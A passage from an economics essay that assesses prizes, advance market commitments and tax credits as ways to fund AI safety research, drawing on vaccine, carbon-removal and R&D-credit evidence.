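| Carbon removal | $100m | $3.3bn of investment and sales of carbon credits | 33 | About 3, counting only research by the teams |

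Such totals can include money meant for other projects, as the Lunar figure shows. Air & Space Magazine's *And the Google Lunar XPRIZE Goes to… No One* reports that the organisers' $300 million included $90.2 million raised by the company behind Team Hakuto just before the competition ended. According to Foust, the company planned to spend that money on two later missions of its own. The chairman of another finalist, Moon Express, said it had started as a business and the prize would have been a bonus. He had reason to play down a prize he had just failed to win, but other finalists also said they would carry on.

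For carbon removal, BriefGlance's *Beyond the Finish Line* gives both the $3.3 billion figure and the roughly $300 million that teams spent on research. The larger figure includes carbon credits bought by companies such as Microsoft, which are product sales rather than research funding. According to XPRIZE, half of the 1,300 teams formed in order to compete, which is the best evidence that the prize had an effect. If those teams did half of the research and would otherwise have done none of it, the ratio of research spending to prize money falls to 1.5. But Scientific American reports that in 2022 a group of technology companies promised to buy $925 million of carbon removal and the United States expanded its subsidies, so some of the new teams would probably have formed anyway. The prize may also have led older teams to spend more, which would raise the ratio.

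Challenge Works sells prize design and management, yet even its review says there is limited convincing evidence that prizes add to the research that would have happened anyway. The review cites a study by Luciano Kay that found an effect in two space competitions. The Ansari prize sped up existing work, while a $2 million contest for rocket-powered landers started research in a small area where there had been none. That fits the earlier advice to pay for work that companies aren't doing at all.

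### Medals at the farm show

The best statistical evidence on prizes that set a goal in advance comes from English farm machinery competitions. *Inducement Prizes and Innovation* (Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas, 2011) analyzes the yearly competitions of the Royal Agricultural Society of England from 1839 to 1939, which had 15,032 entries and 1,986 awards. The Society announced its prizes a year ahead, and its engineers tested the machines on working farms.

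Doubling the prize money for a type of machine brought about 7% more entrants. Doubling the number of cash prizes brought 23% more, while larger prizes did not attract more entrants. The average cash prize was about a third of the price of one machine, so winners benefited mostly from advertising the Society's approval to farmers.

The effect on inventions is harder to see, because prizes might have gone to types of machine that were already improving fast. From 1856 to 1872, however, the Society rotated its prizes among three groups of machinery on a fixed schedule that did not depend on the pace of invention. In those years, an extra medal was associated with 8% more patents in the same category, and a gold medal with 12% to 16% more. Doubling the prize money raised patents by less than 1%. Across the whole century, the prizes had no clear effect on patents.

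They also checked whether inventors had simply switched from other types of farm machinery and found no sign that they had. Patents also rose among people who never entered, perhaps because they learned from the prizes which machines farmers needed. But the three-year cycle was predictable, so an inventor could hold back a finished idea until the right show, and they acknowledge that this could inflate their result.

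A medal for safety research may do less than the Society's medals, which helped to sell machines, because a study of why models deceive people has no customers. The medal might still help a researcher find a job or a developer reassure the public.

*Prestige and Profit*, a study of several thousand prizes from the Royal Society of Arts between 1750 and 1850, found that inventors with commercially valuable ideas usually took out patents and ignored the prizes. This was a serious weakness for a society that hoped to promote industry, but it is close to an advantage for safety funders who want work the market neglects. In *Inventing Prizes*, Khan warns that the famous success stories about prizes may be misleading, which is a reason to prefer studies of many prizes to anecdotes about one.

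### Small prizes for finished work

The AI safety prizes paid so far are tiny by comparison, and several reward work that already exists. *Corrigibility Prizes for Existing Work* (Harms, 2026) reports awards of $27,000 in July and $48,000 in September, to about two dozen researchers in all. The prizes were for work on corrigibility, an AI system's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down. One September award gave $14,000 for a method of turning a goal into one that accepts later changes. Harms passed over some of the field's best-known thinkers in favour of less established researchers. The $50,000 contest to find a hidden trigger in a model, described earlier, by contrast set its goal in advance.

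A payment for finished work can't have caused that work. It can affect what people do next only if they expect more prizes, so Harms says the awards should become regular, predictable and large. *How effective are prizes at spurring innovation* gives some evidence that prizes can shift a field. It describes a study of 405 scientific prizes in which winning topics had about 40% more publications than similar topics over the next five to ten years. Those prizes were mostly well known, and a new fund would have to build that reputation. One expert quoted in the same review thought that a $50,000 award might need a budget of $500,000 or more, including publicity and administration.

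Larger sums may come from governments. The *Bipartisan AI Grand Challenges Act of 2026* (2026), a bill before the US Senate, would have the National Science Foundation run competitions with prizes of at least $1 million. In the text published by Senator Booker's office, safety and interpretability (the study of how models work inside) appear in the last of 16 topics, next to privacy and bias. Most of the others, such as health, manufacturing and agriculture, are areas where companies already have customers for AI. Unless the law reserves a share for safety, the agency could spend the whole budget on work that companies are fairly likely to do anyway.

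## Promises to buy a product that does not exist yet

A prize pays for an invention once, but some safety products help only when many people use them, so somebody also has to build a factory, keep the price low and continue supplying the product. An *advance market commitment* pays for each unit sold. Before the product exists, the funder signs a binding promise to buy it or to top up the price buyers pay. The economists Michael Kremer and Rachel Glennerster proposed the idea in 2004 for vaccines against diseases such as malaria, whose victims are mostly too poor to cover the cost of research.

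### The vaccine contract, step by step

The first large commitment was for vaccines against pneumococcus, a bacterium that was killing more than 700,000 young children a year. In 2007 five governments and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion. Gavi, an international alliance that buys vaccines for poorer countries, ran the scheme from 2009.

1. The funders wrote a specification listing the minimum that a vaccine had to do. An independent committee judged whether each product met it.
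2. They committed the money in advance. The World Bank held the donors' payments and stood behind their pledges.
3. They topped up the price. A manufacturer received an extra $3.50 a dose on roughly the first fifth of the doses it supplied.
4. In return, the manufacturer accepted a cap of $3.50 a dose on the ordinary price, which Gavi and the receiving countries paid between them.
5. Both sides signed a contract. The manufacturer promised to supply a share of the 200 million doses wanted each year, for ten years, and got the same share of the fund.

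A company that promised 50 million doses a year was therefore entitled to a quarter of the fund, or $375 million. Spread over 500 million doses, this money raised the average price from $3.50 to $4.25 a dose. The extra money came early, when the company had to pay for a factory.

### A buyer who pays only for production

The contract fixes the price early because the buyer has reason to offer less once the research is finished. Suppose a company has to spend $300 million on research and a factory. A donor wants 100 million doses, each of which costs $2 to make and is worth $7 to the donor. The project would produce a net gain of $200 million. But once the company has spent the $300 million, it will accept any price above $2 a dose. If the two sides split the difference at $4.50, the company earns $250 million above its production costs and loses $50 million overall. A company that expects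 this outcome won't start the project.

Economists call this *hold-up*. *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020) models it as a bargain in which the company gets a fixed share of the gain from trade. The smaller that share, the less the company invests. In the example, the company would need at least 60%. A prize for a working vaccine could cover the cost of the research, but the winner would still have to build a factory and then bargain with the same buyer.

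A prize can also reward a product that meets the specification but that nobody wants to use. To prevent this, an advance market commitment normally makes the user pay part of the price. Kremer and colleagues call this small payment a "kill switch", because a country that has to pay even a little won't order a useless vaccine. They would not leave the decision to the donor because, with its money already committed, it could gain by agreeing with the company to approve a poor product and share the fund.

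They also found that a fixed fund can fail to produce bigger factories. If there is only one manufacturer and the fund earns interest until it is paid out, a larger factory empties the fund sooner and the company gains nothing by building it. The vaccine contract avoided this by tying each company's share of the fund to the quantity it promised, so a company that offered half as much got half the money.

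### How much the $1.5 billion changed

In 2010 GSK and Pfizer each promised 30 million doses a year, and later promised more. According to *Advance Market Commitments* (2020), by the same three economists, 60 of the 73 eligible countries were using the vaccine by 2016, and nearly half of the children in all 73 were receiving all their doses by 2018. The price had fallen to $2.90 by early 2020. That June, the Serum Institute of India became the third supplier, at $2. Gavi (2020) estimated that the vaccine would have reached 225 million children and prevented 700,000 deaths by the end of the year, and said the scheme had achieved all its goals.

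One aim of the scheme was to speed up research, but the evidence suggests it did not. A vaccine against the strains common in rich countries had been on sale since 2000, and vaccines covering the strains in poorer countries were already in late-stage trials when the donors made their pledge. Gavi's own final evaluation found no evidence that the scheme had accelerated new products, though it encouraged companies to put several doses in one vial, which cut costs.

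The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) thinks the donors chose the wrong disease. Its *Analysis and Critique of the Advance Market Commitment (AMC)* (2020) argues that poor countries lacked the vaccine because of its price, not a lack of research, and that 82% of the fund went to Pfizer and GSK. Supply fell short by up to 29 million doses between 2012 and 2014, and MSF estimates that 26 million children were born without access as a result.

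The case for the scheme is that it got vaccines to children faster. Kremer and colleagues compared the pneumococcal vaccine with the rotavirus vaccine, which Gavi bought over a similar period without an advance commitment. Pneumococcal coverage in Gavi's countries caught up with the world average almost five years sooner than rotavirus coverage did. If it had grown as slowly as rotavirus coverage, 67 million fewer infants would have been immunised. If the commitment caused the whole difference, the $1.24 billion subsidy paid to Pfizer and GSK works out to about $18 per extra child immunised.

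The scheme probably didn't cause the whole difference. Gavi's *Pneumococcal AMC outcomes and impact evaluation* attributes part of the result to other programmes and an earlier World Health Organization recommendation, and the economists say they have no valid way of knowing what would have happened without the scheme. They also helped design it.

MSF also thinks Gavi could have paid less if it had made the companies disclose their costs. Kremer and colleagues concede that at least one company would probably have accepted less, but they calculate that offering $3.50 was still better than offering $2 if there was even a 4% risk that the companies would refuse the lower price. This reasoning is sound when a refusal would lead to many deaths, but a company that knows the funder reasons this way has an incentive to seem reluctant.

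The commitment seems to have paid for factories and earlier delivery of vaccines that companies had already mostly developed. That is useful, but it isn't evidence that a promise to buy will produce an invention.

### Carbon removal, where the technology was younger

Frontier, owned by the payments firm Stripe, is a better test of that. It manages the $925 million commitment that overlapped with the carbon removal prize, and buys permanent carbon removal for other companies. According to ESG Today's *Frontier Raises Over $900 Million for Carbon Removal Investments*, the first buyers in 2022 were Stripe, Alphabet, Shopify, Meta and McKinsey. A further $915 million in June 2026 brought the total to $1.8 billion.

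Frontier's specification is looser than the vaccine one. Its *An advance market commitment to buy $1.8B of permanent carbon removal* requires storage lasting more than 1,000 years and a path to less than $100 a ton, and experts judge whether a supplier has such a path. Frontier also agrees a separate price with each supplier instead of offering everyone the same top-up. Small companies can get $250,000 to $1.5 million in advance, but Frontier pays for larger contracts, of about $10 million to $50 million, only on delivery.

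By October 2026, Frontier's *Progress* page listed contracts for 1.84 million tons of carbon removal worth $679 million, or about $370 a ton. Suppliers had delivered 91,837 tons, or 5%. Frontier warns that some of the rest may come late or never. Frontier (2026) blamed delays on hardware problems, slow verification and long waits for underground storage. At the past year's pace, the remaining deliveries would take about 27 years. If annual deliveries keep roughly doubling, they would take about four.

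Low deliveries cost the buyers little, since most of the money is due only after the carbon has been removed, but they make it too early to say whether the promise worked. In *$915M in new funding to drive carbon removal's next phase of growth* (2026), Frontier counts hundreds of companies in the field, up from a dozen or so in 2022, but the prize and government subsidies also drew companies in.

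Frontier is now most worried about who will buy when its money runs out. Its new contracts last eight to ten years and go to projects in places where government policy is likely to cover the cost afterwards. The vaccine scheme had Gavi as a lasting customer. A safety product that only the funder wants will have no buyers once the fund ends.

### A device that lets chips run models but not train them

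Governments that agreed to limit AI development might let data centres run existing models but not train new ones. Each government would want proof that the others were complying. Delaney suggests an advance market commitment for a set number of devices that could be added to data centres to provide this proof.

The technical idea relies on chips having to exchange far more data to train a model than to run a finished one. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes dividing the chips into small groups, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones between groups. Training a large model uses thousands of chips, which repeatedly send each other corrections about as large as the model. If those corrections come to a trillion bytes, sending them takes 20 seconds at 400 gigabits a second and more than two hours at 1 gigabit a second, and training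 needs thousands of such exchanges. A 1,000-word answer from a finished model is a few thousand bytes, so the slow connection hardly affects it.

The specification would have to set a maximum connection speed, with a margin, because developers can compress the corrections or send them less often. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) gives requirements for a related device, which records a data centre's traffic. The device must capture everything entering or leaving, hide the operator's secrets from the inspector, fit existing sites with 100,000 chips or more, and add as little delay as possible. A funder could borrow most of these requirements but would need to set a numerical limit on the delay.

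Suppose research on the device costs $30 million, each unit costs $200 to make, and data-centre operators will pay $250 each for 100,000 units. The maker earns $50 a unit, or $5 million in total, which leaves it $25 million short of covering the research. A top-up of $250 a unit would let it break even, and a top-up of $300 would give it a profit of $5 million.

| Situation | Top-up per unit | Average earnings above production cost | Average profit after research | Average cost to the funder |
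|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research certain to succeed | none | 5 | −25 | 0 |
| Research certain to succeed | $300 | 35 | 5 | 30 |
| Even chance of failure | $300 | 17.5 | −12.5 | 15 |
| Even chance of failure | $550 | 30 | 0 | 27.5 |
| Two makers, both certain to succeed, sharing sales | $550 | 30 each | 0 each | 55 |

*Last three columns in millions of dollars.*

If the research has a 50% chance of failing, the maker needs a top-up of about $550, and more if it dislikes risk. The funder then has to set aside $55 million but spends only $27.5 million on average. The last row shows the cost of having a second maker, which protects the funder against shortages and high prices later. Each maker then sells only half as many units but still has to cover its own research costs.

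The figures also depend on operators buying 100,000 devices. With a $300 top-up and no risk of failure, the maker loses money if it sells fewer than about 86,000. If the governments never sign their agreement, it may sell none. No maker can do much about that risk, so the funder should carry it by guaranteeing to buy a minimum number. The contract should also cap the price of any units after the first 100,000 at, say, $250, so that operators who have come to depend on the device don't face a sudden increase.

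The kill switch also needs to change. A country that buys a vaccine wants it to work, but an operator that has to install this device might prefer one that doesn't, so its willingness to pay $250 isn't evidence of quality. The people relying on the device, such as the other government's inspectors, should make the decision after their engineers have tried to bypass it.

### Buying access to helpful AI

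In his Forethought note, MacAskill proposed advance commitments for helpful AI capabilities and suggested that benchmarks might measure those capabilities, but he didn't say how a contract would work. Such a contract would differ from the vaccine contract in two important ways. Supply matters less because software needs no factory, although running it takes computing power. General AI models also keep improving, so they may meet the specification even if nobody responds to the promise.

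If a government had promised money in 2025 for the first AI to win a large forecasting tournament, it would have had to pay in September 2026 for a result that start-ups were already pursuing.

Suppose a government offers $50 million for a system that reaches a fixed score within three years. The chance that some company builds one is 60% without the offer and 80% with it. The government pays $40 million on average to raise the chance of success by 20 percentage points, or $200 million for each success that the offer caused.

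A better specification would compare the system with the best general model on sale on the day of delivery. For ministers who need conditional forecasts, it might require the system to beat that model by a stated margin on several hundred questions about the effects of policies, all written after the developer had frozen the system. If general models became good enough first, the government would pay the developer nothing and buy one of those instead. The contract has to include this rule from the start, because developers would face hold-up again if officials could cancel later on the grounds that general models seemed good enough.

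The moving target has drawbacks. Developers would ask for a larger payment, because they could build what the government wanted and still lose if a rival released a better general model a month earlier. A company that sells both kinds of system could also delay its best general model to make its specialised one look better. Including other companies' models in the comparison reduces this problem, but only if one of them is nearly as good as the delayed model.

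Users should pay part of the price here too. If a ministry has to pay $200 a month per user from its own budget, and a general model costs the same, it will buy the specialised system only if that system is better. This test catches faults that the benchmark misses, and it works here because the ministry wants good advice.

Even with these protections, the approach suits only some capabilities. Hold-up is a problem when one buyer, or a few acting together, can force the price down. If a government offers too little for forecasting tools, their developer can sell to hedge funds. A developer of treaty-verification tools has almost nobody else to sell to, so its position is much closer to that of a company making vaccines for poor countries.

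Political pressure may push governments towards commitments to buy products that are nearly finished. Kremer and colleagues warn that companies with such products have stronger reasons to lobby than those with early ideas, and that politicians like results while they are still in office. They suggest launching several commitments together, some for quick results and others for distant ones.

### When an ordinary purchase is enough

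A government doesn't need an advance market commitment if the product already exists or if a competent contractor could build it from known parts. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) says that data centres designed to protect AI models from theft by hostile states can be built today with proven technologies. A government that wants one can invite bids and sign a contract before the builder spends much.

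The same applies when research is cheap compared with the order. If the device above cost $3 million to develop instead of $30 million, the $5 million from sales would cover it, and a firm order for 100,000 units would be enough. Equipment for monitoring data-centre traffic may be partly in this position. Cankaya says in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that the underlying technology exists in commodity hardware but that security and integration still need research. A small grant for that research, followed by a normal purchase, would probably be simpler than a fund that stays locked up for years. By contrast, *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) says that verifying data-centre regulation more fully would need new hardware and a few years of serious effort, which makes a promise to buy more reasonable.

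Governments can also place an ordinary order before a product exists. In 2020 the United States agreed to pay Pfizer about $2 billion for 100 million doses of a Covid-19 vaccine if regulators authorised it. The contract named the seller, fixed the quantity and involved no separate fund. This kind of order makes sense when the government knows who can do the work and is sure to want the result. An open commitment is more useful when the government doesn't know which company will succeed.

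## Tax credits for safety research

A tax credit cuts a company's tax bill by a share of what it spends on approved work. The company picks the project, pays for it and claims the credit afterwards, so no official has to choose between proposals. A deduction is weaker because it only lowers the company's taxable income. At the American corporate rate of 21%, a $10 million credit saves a company $10 million, while a $10 million deduction saves it $2.1 million. *Tax incentives for AI safety*, a forum post, suggested an extra deduction equal to half of safety researchers' salaries. That would be worth about 10.5 cents for each dollar of salary, and the post's author thought the idea had more problems than benefits.

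In the five-company example, a 50% credit raises total research from 4 units to 8. The government pays $4 million and gets 4 extra units. Grants of $4 million would have added nothing because of crowding out. A credit avoids this because a company that cuts its own spending also loses the credit.

The weakness of a tax credit is that it pays only part of a project's cost. With a 25% credit, a company will do a $1 million project only if the project is worth at least $750,000 to it. A project worth more than $1 million would have gone ahead anyway, and one worth only $100,000 still won't happen. So a credit mostly adds work that companies nearly wanted to do without it.

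The United States has had a general research credit since 1981, and developers can already claim it for some safety work. They can also claim it for much of their capabilities work, so it gives them no reason to prefer safety and may even favour capabilities. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The Federal Research and Development (R&D) Tax Credit* (2026), qualifying research has to help develop a new or improved product or process for the company to sell or use. Training a better coding assistant easily fits this definition, but a general study of why models deceive people may not.

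### Two American proposals

In March 2025 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation proposed a separate tax credit for safety research. Its *AI Security Tax Incentive* would give developers 25% of their spending on research in eight areas. To qualify, a developer would have to spend more than it did the year before, publish its findings with any dangerous details redacted, and keep a public policy on how it assesses and manages the risks of its models. The Treasury and the IRS would run the scheme with advice from technical agencies, and it would expire after ten years.

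The publication rule is the best part of the plan, since it turns a private finding into a public good. But publication also makes the finding worth less to the developer, which might prefer to give up the credit and keep its most useful results private. The list of eight areas is less well chosen, since it includes not only alignment and protection against attacks but also data privacy and "human-AI collaboration", which developers study to sell products.

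The size of the credit proposed in Haykel's *AI Security Tax Incentives* is unclear. Haykel gives the example of a developer with $1 billion of income and $40 million of qualifying research, takes 25% of the $40 million, and calls that $10 million "tax-exempt" income. A $10 million credit would be worth 25 cents per dollar of research, but $10 million of untaxed income would be worth only about 5 cents. The example also applies the 25% to all of the developer's qualifying research, although the plan is meant to reward new spending.

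Eyal-Cohen and Arbel propose a wider scheme. Developers would get a credit for safety research, buyers would get one for choosing secure AI products, and the government would take back tax benefits from unsafe developers and spend the money on public safety work. Their 2025 draft, *Tax Levers For A Safer AI Future*, also included larger tax penalties for more serious failures.

*Catalytic Regulation* (Arbel, 2026) suggests a buyer's credit of perhaps 10% of what a business pays for a certified system. Certification would cover properties that customers don't fully pay for, such as resistance to misuse. Arbel compares the credit with American tax breaks for efficient appliances, which led Korean and Japanese manufacturers to redesign their products. A buyer's credit could likewise influence foreign developers that American law can't easily reach.

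The credit could also be very expensive. If customers spent $10 billion a year on certified systems, a 10% credit would cost $1 billion, more than twice Fox's estimate of what the world spends on alignment research. Most of the money would go to customers who would have bought the same system anyway. For a developer with $5 billion in sales, certification would be worth up to $500 million a year to its customers. The developer would therefore have a strong incentive to pass the test, by making its system safer if the test is good or by gaming the test if it isn't.

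If the government can take back only safety credits, a developer that never did any safety research has nothing to lose, while one that claimed $20 million could lose all of it. Recovering the ordinary research credit as well would put careless developers at risk too. The penalties in the 2025 draft would also have done this, but they need an agreed standard of safety. In a review of the draft, the tax scholar Doron Narotzki lists the lack of accepted measures among its main difficulties.

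### What counts as new spending

A government would like to pay only for research that the tax credit caused. It can't observe which research that is, so it compares a company's spending with a baseline, and the choice of baseline matters more than the credit's headline rate.

Suppose the 25% credit applies only to the increase in spending over last year. A company that spends one more dollar this year gets 25 cents. But that dollar also raises next year's baseline, so the company loses 25 cents of credit next year. At a discount rate of 10%, that loss is worth 22.7 cents today, so the company gains 2.3 cents overall. In the five-company example, a net credit of 2.3 cents per dollar would raise the total from 4 units to about 4.1.

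A company can earn more in credits by spending unevenly. If it spends $40 million every year, it never earns a credit, but if it alternates between $20 million and $60 million, it does the same amount of research and earns a $10 million credit every second year.

In the version that fits Haykel's example, the 25% applies to all spending once the company passes last year's total. An extra dollar of spending then earns the full 25 cents, as long as the company expects to pass the higher total next year as well. But most of the money pays for existing work. The credit also jumps at the threshold, so a company that spent $40 million last year and plans to spend $39.9 million this year can collect about $10 million by adding $200,000 of research, or by relabeling $200,000 of other spending as research.

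The government could instead measure increases from a fixed year before it announced the credit. The table compares the three designs for a company that spent $20 million in that fixed year, $40 million last year and $44 million this year.

| What earns the 25% | Value of one extra dollar of research | Credit this year |
|---|---|---|
| The rise over last year | 2.3 cents | $1m |
| All spending, once it passes last year's | 25 cents | $11m |
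| The rise over a fixed year | 25 cents | $6m |

A fixed base year seems the best option, but it becomes outdated. One version of the American credit still uses spending from the 1980s to set the baseline for older companies. GAO's *Tax Policy* (2009), a report by Congress's auditor, found that some companies got no credit for additional research while others got up to 13%, and that a substantial part of the money rewarded work they would have done anyway. Safety budgets at fast-growing developers would outgrow a fixed baseline much sooner. The baseline could instead be a share of the company's total research spending. A developer that spent 2% of its research budget on safety before the credit would then earn the credit only on safety spending above 2%, however large the budget became. The tax authority would have to check both safety spending and total research spending.

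The United States has already tried a moving baseline. The 1981 credit paid 25% of spending above the average of the previous three years, so an extra dollar of spending raised the baseline by a third of a dollar in each of the next three years. *Do Tax Credits Stimulate R&D Spending?* (Rao, 2016) reports that between 1981 and 1984 the credit was worth less than a tenth of its official rate on average. For some companies its value was negative, because extra spending earned them no credit that year but still raised their future baselines. Congress changed the formula in 1989. Many companies now use a simpler version with a 14% rate, which is worth about 8% because its baseline still moves.

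### Companies with no taxable profit

A frontier developer can have billions of dollars in revenue and still make a loss, because chips and staff cost so much. If a credit can only reduce tax owed, such a company gets nothing from it in the year it does the research. Under the rules for the existing credit, the company can carry the unused amount forward for up to 20 years. Even a profitable company can generally use credits to remove only about three-quarters of its tax bill. At a 10% discount rate, a 25-cent credit is worth about 15.5 cents if the company has to wait five years to use it, and less than 10 cents if it has to wait ten. The same law would therefore pay a profitable technology giant in full and a loss-making AI company much less, regardless of which neglected safety more.

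Haykel suggests that Congress could let companies sell the credit or make it refundable, so that the government pays cash to companies that owe no tax. If a loss-making developer sold its credits for 90 cents on the dollar, a 25% credit would be worth 22.5% to it. A refund avoids that loss and makes the credit very similar to a grant that any qualifying company can claim. Start-ups can already use up to $500,000 a year of research credits to reduce their payroll taxes, but only if they have no more than $5 million in receipts, so no frontier developer could use this option.

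A credit also doesn't directly help universities and nonprofits. It can help them indirectly if it covers research that companies pay them to do, and Congress could offer a higher rate for such contracts. Outside researchers would want to publish, and a company would find it harder to fake a university contract than to relabel an engineer's job as safety research.

### How much research credits buy

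GAO's *Tax Policy and Administration* (1989) estimated that the American credit led to $1 billion to $2.5 billion of extra research between 1981 and 1985, at a cost of $7 billion in tax. That is 14 to 36 cents of extra research for each dollar of lost tax. In those years the moving baseline cancelled most of the incentive, so the estimate is evidence about that design more than about credits in general.

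Rao used confidential tax returns from 1981 to 1991. Under this formula, a company's own spending helps set its credit rate, so comparing companies with high and low rates would have been misleading. Rao therefore used only the changes in each company's rate that came from new laws, calculated from its spending two years earlier. When research became 10% cheaper, the average company's ratio of research spending to sales rose by about 20%. Rao estimated that extending the subsidy would produce $1.80 of new research for each dollar of lost tax revenue.

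A safety credit could work better or worse than that. The five-company example assumes that halving the price of research doubles the amount, which matches older studies, so a 25% credit raises the total from 4 units to 5.3. With a response like the one Rao found, the total would reach about 7. The Congressional Research Service cites recent estimates up to twice as large as Rao's, but even at the top of that range the total would be under 13 units, compared with the example's best amount of 100.

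In Rao's data, companies with no taxable income responded strongly at first but showed no significant lasting response, and small and young companies largely reversed their early increases. Most of the extra spending went to wages, so some of it may only have raised pay, as in Goolsbee's study.

### Renaming ordinary work

Rao also found that companies changed their research, or at least what they reported, to fit the credit's definition. In a sample of companies with both tax returns and public accounts, total research grew less than the research that qualified for the credit. This evidence is suggestive at best because the sample has only 203 observations, and the companies may really have changed their research. A government that pays only for safety research wants companies to shift money into it, but they may just relabel existing work as safety research.

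The best measurement of how much companies rename other expenses as research comes from China, which gave large tax cuts to companies whose research spending passed a set share of sales. In *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021) used tax records to estimate that 24.2% of reported research was renamed spending. An earlier summary of their work (2017) mentions administrative costs among the renamed expenses. The Chinese rule had a cliff like the one in Haykel's example, which makes renaming especially profitable. American enforcement may be stricter, but safety is also much harder to distinguish from capabilities than research is from office costs.

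Arbel replies that developers already have all the incentive they need to work on capabilities, so it would be irrational for them to build elaborate schemes to divert a modest safety subsidy, particularly when exposure would hurt their reputation. This addresses the worry about diverting money, but a developer could also relabel work it would have done anyway, which takes no elaborate scheme. Suppose it spends $100 million training its assistant to follow instructions. If it files this as alignment research, it collects $25 million instead of the roughly $8 million that the ordinary credit would pay. Tax returns are confidential, so it risks little harm to its reputation unless an audit ends in court.

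Auditors have struggled even with the ordinary research credit. In 1989 GAO reported that the IRS had questioned the credit claims of 79% of the corporations it audited, and that many agents found the definition of research unclear. Twenty years later, companies and the IRS were still arguing over what qualified. With a credit for AI safety, the IRS would have to decide whether a training run was for safety, and it has few people who could tell. Arbel says his article with Eyal-Cohen includes provisions for attestation and audit. The publication rule would also help, because outside researchers could see what the money had paid for.

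A safety credit needs its own rule for computing power. The ordinary credit covers rented computer time but generally not equipment, so two developers that run the same safety experiment could get different amounts if one rents its chips and the other owns them. Copying this rule would pay least to the companies with the largest data centres.

### The precedent of orphan drugs

Supporters of a safety credit point to the Orphan Drug Act of 1983, which gave drug companies a tax credit for clinical trials of treatments for rare diseases, broadly those that affect fewer than 200,000 Americans. The rate was 50% until Congress halved it in 2017. Arbel notes that in the decades after the act passed, regulators approved hundreds of drugs for rare diseases, a field that drug companies had mostly abandoned.

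The number of approvals doesn't isolate the credit's effect, because the same law gave companies a period of exclusive sales and medicine advanced a great deal in those years. The Congressional Research Service cites the orphan drug credit as an example of a credit aimed at particular research, but says there is little evidence to guide a government in choosing which research to favour.

Even if the credit deserves much of the praise, safety research differs from drug development because its results are harder to sell. A drug company that develops a treatment for a rare disease can sell it, often at a high price, so the credit only has to cover the costs that sales don't. A developer that finds out why models deceive people has nothing comparable to sell, and under the first proposal it would have to publish the result. A 25% credit leaves it paying the other 75%. The precedent is a better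 fit for safety products, such as tools for checking software, because sales can cover the rest of the cost.

Before a company can claim the drug credit, the Food and Drug Administration must also agree that the drug is for a rare disease. Even so, companies have obtained orphan status for narrow uses of drugs that also sell widely for common conditions. A technical agency could check AI safety projects in the same way before the work began. The tax authority would then not have to judge research it is badly placed to assess, but the credit would lose some of the simplicity that makes it attractive.

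### Rewarding the companies that create the risk

Many people will object to giving tax money to some of the world's richest companies to study the dangers their own products create. A factory that pollutes a river normally has to pay for the damage, and few voters would want to pay the factory to pollute less.

Arbel responds that the credit is meant to change how companies spend their money, not to help companies that are short of it. Drug companies could afford to study rare diseases in 1983 but chose not to. On this view, the drug credit worked by changing where they spent their next dollar, and a safety credit would do the same when a research director decides which team gets the next engineers or chips. OpenAI's broken promise of computing power supports Arbel's argument, because the company had the chips and used them for other things.

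The reply is sound for the next dollar, but a badly designed credit also pays for all the earlier dollars. If the credit covers all spending by the company whose safety spending rises from $40 million to $44 million, taxpayers give it $11 million. Even if the credit caused the whole rise, that is $2.75 for each extra dollar of research, compared with $1.50 under the fixed baseline. Much of the objection is about the baseline, and a careful design can meet that part of it.

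It also helps to compare the credit with what taxpayers already do. Congress's tax estimators expect the general research credit to cost $188.9 billion from 2025 to 2029, or about $38 billion a year. A 25% credit on the $400 million in Fox's estimate would cost $100 million, less than 0.3% of that. So taxpayers already help to pay for research that makes models more capable, and refusing a safety credit would not end that support. (The $100 million assumes little renaming. If developers could pass off $10 billion of ordinary work as safety research, the credit would cost $2.5 billion.)

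The rest of the objection is about who should pay. A government could fund the credit with a levy on frontier developers, perhaps in proportion to the computing power they use for training. Developers as a group would then pay for the scheme, and those that did the most safety research would get the most back. The levy would have to pass despite industry lobbying, though, and it would charge companies whether or not they wanted to take part, while supporters like the credit mainly because it is voluntary.

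### In Congress

That attraction has not yet been enough to get a safety credit enacted. In March 2025 Axios reported that Americans for Responsible Innovation was pressing Republicans, who had almost no interest in new AI rules, to include its credit in that year's large tax and spending bill. The bill became law that summer without the credit. It did restore companies' right to deduct research costs immediately, which helps capabilities research as much as safety research. In February 2026 the Congressional Research Service described four federal research credits: two general ones, one for basic research at universities, and one for energy research. Eyal-Cohen and Arbel's broader plan is still an academic proposal, which Arbel was still advocating in April 2026.

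If Congress passes a safety credit, it should not count on correcting the details later. GAO recommended changes to the general credit's baseline in 2009, and in February 2026 it noted that Congress had not made them. The ten-year limit in the first proposal would at least force a vote, but a shorter limit would suit AI better.

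## When subsidies to competing developers backfire

Cheaper chips or staff let a developer test its systems for longer, and a developer with no rivals has no reason to hurry. If it has rivals, though, it may use the savings to get ahead, and they may take more risk to catch up. Economists have built several models of such races, which can't predict the chance of a real disaster but help to identify the payments most likely to backfire.

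### How a race turns cheap computing into risk

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, modelled developers that buy computing power and split it between performance and safety. Better performance raises a developer's chance of winning a prize, such as leadership of the market. A disaster caused by any developer hurts them all. If the prize is worth 1, a developer's expected payoff is

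u = σq − (1 − σ)d − r(Xs + Xp)

- Xs and Xp are the amounts of computing power the developer uses for safety and for performance, and r is the price of a unit.
- q is its chance of winning, which equals its performance divided by the total performance of all developers.
- σ is the chance that no developer causes a disaster.
- d is what a disaster costs the developer, on top of losing the prize.

Performance is p = B·Xp^β, where B is the developer's productivity and β sets how quickly performance grows with computing. Safety is s = A·Xs^α·p^(−θ), where A and α play the same roles for safety. θ sets how much harder it is to make a better-performing system safe, so a high θ means a large safety tax. Safety is measured as odds, so a developer with s = 15 has a 15 in 16 chance of not causing a disaster. σ is the product of these chances across all developers.

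A lone developer wins whatever its performance, so it has no reason to buy more performance and puts cheaper computing into safety. With rivals, Jensen and colleagues had to search by computer, across many parameter values, for an equilibrium in which no developer gains by changing only its own plan. Their results are patterns in those calculations, not proofs.

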